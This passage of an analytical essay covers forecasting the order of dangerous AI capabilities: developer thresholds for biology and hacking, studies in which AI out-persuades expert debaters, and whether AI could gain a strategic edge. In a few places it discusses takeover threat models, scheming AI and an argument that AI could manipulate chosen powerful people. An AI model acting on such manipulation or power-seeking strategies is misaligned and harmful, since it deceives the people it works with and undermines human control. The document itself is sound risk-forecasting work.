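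| Developer | Biology | Hacking | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025: could not rule out (Claude Opus 4) | no formal threshold in its 2025 policy | not reached as of November 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | August 2025: early warning (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) | June 2025: early warning (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | not reached as of November 2025 |
| OpenAI | July 2025: treated as High (ChatGPT agent) | February 2026: treated as High (GPT-5.3 Codex); September 2026: Critical (Astra) | below High in 2026 (GPT-5.6) |

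OpenAI kept its High rating in biology for GPT-5 (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2025). It released its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High hacking ability in March 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). Biology therefore reached the High level well before hacking at OpenAI, but Google DeepMind's first warning was about hacking.

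These dates don't give the order in which AI exceeded experts, because the thresholds measure different things. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns helping people with only basic training to make a known threat. Its High threshold in AI self-improvement requires a model to be as useful to the company's researchers as a capable mid-career research engineer. Helping a novice is much easier than matching an expert. Suppose a novice succeeds at some task 2% of the time and an expert 60%. A model that raises the novice's chance to 10% makes success five times as likely, but the novice using the model still succeeds far less often than the expert.

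Developers also act on biology before they have proof. Anthropic added its safeguards because it could no longer show that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, though it had not established that the model was above it. METR explains that developers used to rule out danger partly by citing biology tests on which models did worse than experts. Once models outperformed experts on most of these tests, developers needed laboratory trials to learn more. The trial of 153 novices cost $1.9 million, and developers launched four new leading models while it was running. Slow feedback may delay the ability, but it can still raise concern earlier because it also delays any evidence that the ability is missing.

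The possible damage matters too. If a biological attack could do a hundred times as much harm as a cyberattack, a developer has as much reason to act on the biological risk as on the cyber risk, even if the biological attack is one hundredth as likely.

Hacking seems to have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold before biology did, although biology had reached the lower threshold, High, seven months before hacking. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in hacking, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level. Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical.

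OpenAI rates a model Critical in hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Few human experts could do either. A threshold near expert level thus produced the order that speed of feedback would predict, while a threshold based on helping novices did not. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) included tests for Critical ability in biology and hacking, but only for High ability in AI self-improvement.

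### Persuasion against human experts

Developers disagree about whether persuasion needs a threshold. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its safety policy in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September.

The best evidence comparing AI with expert persuaders comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The persuader was either a person or an AI model, and nobody told participants which. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated.

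The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in each expert group. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings compared with the control group.

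| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

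AI's advantage came mostly from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all groups, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were largely unable to tell them apart.

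The human baseline may also be fairly weak, because persuaders seldom learn exactly what worked. Debaters hear from judges and canvassers see donations, but neither group usually measures how much listeners' opinions changed. The coaching gave debaters this information, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. More practice might have helped, but it would not have enabled them to type five times as much.

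Most of the persuasive effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. After four and a half months, there was no detectable effect on new donations.

A change in attitude may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated.

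### Training on measured changes of opinion

Feedback on persuasion can be fast. A vote may be years away, but a survey can measure a change of opinion right after a ten-minute conversation, and thousands of people can take part at once. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used such measurements in training. Its experiments involved 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The study used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the most promising one.

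Using a reward model to choose among a model's replies added only 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open models and about 0.6 points to that of leading commercial models. It lifted a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Training models to imitate the roughly 9,000 most persuasive conversations made no measurable difference. Reinforcement learning might achieve more, because it could change the persuading model itself, as it does in mathematics, while the reward model could only choose among replies that model already produced.

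The models that beat the debaters in 2026 were ordinary commercial ones told to provide a lot of information. The researchers hadn't trained them further on measured changes of opinion, so AI apparently didn't need that feedback to exceed human experts at persuasion in text.

Human feedback is also expensive compared with running a proof checker. Suppose individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, and one style of argument shifts opinion by an average of 2 points more than another. To have a 95% chance of identifying the better style, an experimenter needs about 540 conversations with each. At £12 an hour, the rate in the 2026 experiments, 1,080 conversations of 14 minutes cost about £3,000.

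Simulated listeners are much cheaper than human ones. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model on language models playing the listener. The trained model was about as persuasive as some larger models but less persuasive than the leading ones. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) measures the simulated listener's belief after every turn, so each message gets its own reward. But simulated listeners are an imperfect test, because a model may learn arguments that work on language models and fail on people.

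Real conversations with known outcomes would be better training material. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld nearly all the transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

### Persuasion in everyday use

All these experiments recruited people for a conversation in which someone would try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a chatbot can persuade people in ordinary use. Before the experiment began, 3,160 American voters spent four weeks using a chatbot built to resemble commercial products. Over the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved opinions by only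 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued its case moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a yes-or-no vote, these effects would equal shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen it mention basic income. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. Low exposure can't explain the whole difference, though, and a passing remark evidently persuades much less than a sustained argument. Even if the entire effect came from the 60% who saw a mention, it would average 0.057 standard deviations among them, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

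### Is far stronger persuasion possible?

Sceptics doubt that AI can become far more persuasive than people, because listeners resist, societies adapt to new tricks, and much of what shapes an opinion is outside any persuader's control. The 2025 experiments give this view some support. Training a model with ten times more computation added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. At that rate, another 10 points would take roughly two million times more computation. Tailoring arguments to the listener added less than half a point, although *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting findings on this. And if AI persuades mainly by supplying more information, people's reading speed and patience limit how persuasive it can become.

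Models may become more persuasive than these trends suggest. In 2025, two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently after pretraining. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they initially disagreed.

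The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that AI wouldn't need to be far more persuasive than people to be dangerous. Lenin and Napoleon took control of countries using only human abilities, and an AI system could support many ambitious people at once and concentrate on those who made progress. It could also focus on a few powerful targets, such as the heads of AI companies. The post cites users who have damaged their lives after long, delusional exchanges with chatbots as evidence that current models can already have extreme effects. But those users may have been unusually vulnerable, and Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his chance.

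Commenters on the post disagree about how soon AI could become much more persuasive. One expects superhuman persuasion to arrive long after superhuman mathematics, because evolution has optimised people for persuading one another and feedback is slow. Another replies that an AI able to simulate a particular person accurately could try out many arguments in advance. That would give it fast feedback, but nobody has shown that a model can simulate an individual that well. A third points out that cult leaders use social pressure and drugs as well as words.

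The two sides are partly talking about different things. The experiments measure the average effect on strangers, mostly after one short conversation. They provide evidence against the idea that a chatbot can covertly convert a whole population, but much less evidence about what an AI system could do to one carefully chosen person over months of openly friendly contact.

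## How should a forecaster rank dangerous capabilities that have not yet arrived?

A forecaster who expects "superhuman persuasion" in a certain year could mean that AI sways the average stranger in a short chat or that it wins over one carefully chosen person over months. Other dangerous capabilities are just as easy to confuse, so the forecaster should define the harm before ranking anything. The following procedure uses the predictors compared so far and adds investment, because money can pay for better data and checkers:

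1. State the harm and the lowest level of ability that would cause it. That could be helping a novice, helping an expert, or outperforming the best groups of people without any help.
2. Break the capability into steps, and cross out any step that AI can leave to people or ordinary software.
3. For each remaining step, ask how fast and reliable the feedback is, whether a simulator or stored data exists, how good the prior is, how strong the human experts are, and how much developers are investing.
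4. Estimate when AI will be good enough at each step, starting from the recent trend if somebody has measured one. The capability arrives with the slowest necessary step.
5. Repeat the estimate under different assumptions, and note which of them change the order.

The first step matters because AI can provide uplift long before it surpasses human experts. Suppose a plan has four steps and a person has a 50% chance of completing each, so the whole plan succeeds about 6% of the time. If AI makes two of the steps certain, the person succeeds 25% of the time, four times as often. The same AI working alone would always fail if it couldn't do one of the other two steps.

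The second step prevents the opposite mistake of waiting for abilities that AI doesn't need. The forum post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* gives the example of an AI system that is bad at handling a Rubik's Cube but can pay someone to solve one if it ever needs to.

The fourth step is harder than it looks because the date for each skill is uncertain. Suppose a capability requires three skills, and AI has a 50% chance of mastering each by the end of 2028. If the three dates are independent, the chance that AI will have all three skills by then is only 12.5%. If the same general improvement drives all three, the chance could be close to 50%. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate how closely progress in different skills is linked, as well as a date for each skill.

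### Strategic action over months

For example, *Not all capabilities will be created equal* divides strategic action in politics or business, such as winning an election or taking over a market, into predicting people and groups, social skills such as persuasion and coalition building, and planning over years while adjusting to events. The table divides it slightly more finely, and its entries are rough judgements.

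| Step | Feedback | Data or simulator | Prior | Human experts | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and summarise information | fast, mostly reliable | plentiful | strong | slow | heavy |
| Predict events | slow and noisy | many past questions | strong | a few are very good | growing |
| Predict the effects of one's own actions | slow, and missing for actions not taken | few experiments | uncertain | rarely measured | small |
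| Persuade and negotiate | fast in surveys, otherwise slow | mostly private | strong | behind AI in written conversation | moderate |
| Carry out and revise a plan | months, very noisy | few complete records | weak | strong, but hard to measure | growing |

AI has nearly caught up with professionals at predicting events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best programs by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that luck could easily produce. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual program.

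Predicting the effects of an action is a different task. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, such as how a victory for one party would change the chance of a stock market crash, among the remaining challenges for AI. Feedback on such forecasts is worse than on ordinary ones because only one of the possibilities happens. A party that considers ten coalition partners and chooses one never learns how the other nine would have worked out.

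Business has an advantage here because companies can test some decisions by experiment. An online shop can show two prices to random halves of its customers and know within a day which one earns more, but it can't test a merger this way. AI should therefore overtake people at pricing and advertising well before it does at mergers or coalitions, although all of these count as strategy.

The last step is probably the slowest. Suppose one strategist's six-month plans succeed 60% of the time and another's 50%. Each would have to carry out about 130 plans for the better strategist to have a 95% chance of being ahead, which would take 65 years if each ran one plan at a time. This makes it hard for both AI and people to learn from real campaigns. The human experts may therefore be weaker than their reputations suggest, and AI could overtake them without anyone being able to prove it.

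By this reasoning, AI should outperform the best groups of people at strategy only after it can do independent research, because a researcher at least gets a score within hours or days. The order is very different if capabilities are ranked by uplift, or how much AI helps the people using it. A campaign manager can already use AI to read everything opponents publish, forecast events about as well as professionals and draft persuasive messages. If that much help is enough to cause the harm, strategic action belongs near the top of the list.

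A good simulator of human behaviour would change the first result. If it could play out six months of a campaign in one minute, 130 trials would take about two hours. But the simulator would have to be right about how people react to unusual moves, or an AI system trained on it would learn to exploit its errors. Even with a perfect simulator, the system would need money, legal authority and people's trust, which take time to acquire.

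The ranking also changes if skills carry over from tasks whose results can be checked reliably, as seems to have happened with hacking. Slow feedback on strategy would then matter much less, because the system would learn most of what it needs from those tasks.

| Assumption | Slowest necessary step | Likely date of superior strategic action |
|---|---|---|
| No good simulator, little transfer | choosing and revising plans | well after independent AI research |
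| Good simulator of people | gaining money, access and trust | possibly before independent AI research |
| Strong transfer from checkable tasks | gaining money, access and trust | soon after independent AI research |

The record supports the view that AI capabilities transfer to some new tasks but not to others. Models beat champion debaters without being specifically trained to persuade, which suggests a good deal of transfer. But models of the same generation, though excellent at the engineering in their own research, failed at judging the research.

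### Does AI have an advantage at long-term strategy?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that AI's advantage lies mainly in work with short-term goals, meaning products that people can judge on their own merits, such as a piece of software or a bridge design. A company's ten-year strategy has a long-term goal, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out. Barak and Edelman expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

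Barak and Edelman's main reason is that the world becomes unpredictable over long periods. Sophisticated weather models clearly beat simple ones over days, but over longer periods every forecast falls back towards the seasonal average and the advantage disappears. They think sophisticated strategies lose their advantage in the same way when they depend on the reactions of many people over many years. They add that the learning signal weakens as the number of decisions grows, because each one brings another chance of a dead end.

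Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. This is weak evidence, because medical schools select students largely by academic ability and company boards don't. Barak and Edelman reply that companies spend so much on executives that they would hire cleverer ones if doing so were profitable. That assumes boards can recognise a good strategist, which is doubtful when it takes 130 plans to tell a 60% success rate from a 50% one.

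The most important part of their argument is that an AI system with long-term plans would compete against people who have AI engineers, analysts and security experts of their own, so it would need to be much better at strategy itself to win. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* accepts a similar standard but reaches the opposite conclusion about what to watch. It defines a "strategically superhuman" agent as one that takes real-world action better than the best groups of people, and argues that this ability could cause humanity to lose control. In the comments, the post's author concedes that human groups will improve as their tools do, but expects AI agents to be able to use most of the same tools.

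Unpredictability doesn't rule out a large strategic advantage. If a company reacts slightly better than its rivals and grows 1% more than they do each month, its size relative to theirs will be 3.3 times what it was after ten years, even if nobody can foresee anything beyond a few weeks. Long projects may also be easier to divide than Barak and Edelman assume. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points out that people nearly always break years-long work into smaller milestones, and that very few tasks inherently take a year. This is convincing for software, where a team can test each part. In politics, milestones such as polls and donations help only if they predict the final result, and a party can lead in the polls for months and then lose.

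Evidence since 2022 supports Barak and Edelman on some points. AI became very strong at software, hacking and mathematics, as they expected, while nobody has yet shown that it outperforms good executives over several years. But they also doubted that intelligence gives much advantage in social manipulation, which they compared to talking a dog out of a bone. The 2026 persuasion experiments count against this, at least for written conversation.

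One comment on their essay raises a problem with the categories. The mathematician Richard Hamilton spent many years on a programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, and nobody knew it would work until Grigori Perelman completed it. That was long-term strategy by human standards, but AI can do such work much faster, as the 88-hour solution to the Navier–Stokes problem showed. It can't speed up an election campaign in the same way, because voters need time to react. Strategy may therefore stay slow for AI mainly where it depends on how quickly other people act.

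### Forecasts of order and timing

The order in which capabilities arrive matters less if general ability raises all skills nearly together. Epoch AI notes that models' scores on tests of mathematics, computer use, software and hacking are strongly correlated, perhaps because they reflect one underlying ability. This doesn't establish that strategic skill will improve too, because all of those tests are scored automatically.

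The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the gaps between capabilities to be short. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a system that a company would rather keep, even if it lost all its human researchers, than have the world's best human researchers without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the leading human experts at virtually all tasks. In November 2026, all the members who made forecasts expected the first milestone in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, and gave the second a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If these forecasts are right, AI might surpass human experts at strategy soon after it automates research.

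METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled was their biggest single reason. Since METR attributed most of the increase to AI, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They then applied several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
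|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research judgement | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of their earlier model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of these methods depend on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible errors, and couldn't explain why their earlier model was wrong. Others who revised their forecasts that month reached different conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. He also covers many sceptics.

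Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) asks instead which changes to society will come first. It describes three possible paths. In the first, AI changes little until automated research suddenly produces superintelligence. In the second, AI agents transform the economy while people learn to manage them, and the sudden acceleration comes later. In the third, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. Forethought tentatively expects this third kind of change to come before anything like superintelligent agents.

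Forethought also considers how long people take to adopt a technology, which a ranking based on ability alone would miss. AI could be good enough to advise governments years before any government relies on it. Investors and policymakers can also change the order by speeding up some uses of AI and slowing down others.

### How past forecasts fared

The longest scored record comes from a 2016 survey in which AI researchers estimated when 32 tasks would become feasible. Levermore (2023) judged that ten had become feasible by February 2023, while the researchers' answers implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. When he randomly reassigned their dates among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31. The researchers apparently knew something about the order, though he tried only one shuffle.

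The researchers had given eight tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within about five and a half years, and Levermore found that four of them had been achieved. Three of the other four were games (StarCraft, Angry Birds, and Atari games with only 20 minutes of practice), and the fourth was folding laundry. Of the six tasks achieved sooner than expected, five involved language or code, such as writing Python and answering open-ended questions, and the sixth was making a video from a photograph. These surprises went against the rule that tasks with small action spaces come first, since an Angry Birds player mostly chooses the angle and force of a slingshot. Levermore counted only achievements that somebody had made public, so part of the reason may be that laboratories had little interest in Angry Birds.

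For 2025 there is a more detailed record. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineering (RE-Bench, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking puzzles (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
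| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI's biology risk level rises to High | 30% chance | yes |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on mathematics and research engineering but underestimated progress in hacking and biology, the two areas most directly linked to misuse. Some had assumed that companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores. Many doubted that models could invent truly new biological threats, and they were apparently right. But OpenAI's High level also covered meaningful help for people with basic training, and the forecasters wrongly expected models to fall short of that too.

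The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored a 2022 tournament and found that forecasters who expected less of AI did worse. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, had given AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about physical technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that extended current trends, which is a good reason to start from the trend.

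Forecasters' errors continued in 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd had predicted a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030, and AI had reached 94% by September 2026. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by then.

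Optimistic scenarios have been both too fast and too slow. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's own scenario. By November 2026, the group thought the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of that scenario. A forecaster who had relied on either figure would have been badly wrong within a year.

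The wording of a question can change a forecast as much as evidence does. In the October 2023 survey by Korzekwa and others, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, a gap of 69 years is hard to justify. Asking about each step separately could help forecasters notice such contradictions.

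### Early evidence and safeguards

A forecaster should look for evidence about the slowest step, because progress on the others changes the date very little. For strategic action, the most useful test would be to have AI predict the results of unpublished randomised experiments. These are conditional forecasts with reliable answers, and high accuracy would suggest that a working simulator of human behaviour is close. Evaluators could also let AI systems run many small businesses for several months with limited budgets and human supervision, and compare their results with those of people who use AI as an assistant.

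Evidence of transfer would matter for every capability on the list. Suppose a new model improves greatly at mathematics and programming, and its developer did no special training in negotiation or planning. If its scores on hidden tests of negotiation and planning improve just as much, the forecaster should move all the capabilities with slow feedback closer together. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* suggests regularly trying AI on real, messy work tasks, even though the scores are less rigorous, because benchmarks mostly track what is easy to measure. Large investments in AI executives or political advisers would be another early sign, because companies would then pay for the missing data.

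A wrong ranking can misdirect safeguards. If governments believe strategic ability is decades away because its feedback is slow, they may never set a threshold for it, and could be left with no tests and no plan if a good simulator speeds up that feedback. If they treat it as the only ability that matters, they may neglect hacking, which has already arrived. Lizka, who co-wrote Forethought's article, warns that preparation for advanced AI could prove almost worthless if it assumes a world much like today's and earlier AI systems have transformed that world by then.

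Governments should start first on the safeguard with the earliest deadline for starting, which may not be for the capability they expect first. Suppose they expect one capability in 12 months and need three months to build a safeguard against it, and expect another in 30 months but need two years. They can wait nine months before starting on the first safeguard, but only six before starting on the second. Since both arrival dates are uncertain, they should start even earlier where a late safeguard would cause the most deaths.

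Some safeguards are useful whatever order dangerous capabilities arrive in. Barak and Edelman recommend using AI to make important computer systems much harder to break into, which would protect them against criminals today and against a scheming AI system later.
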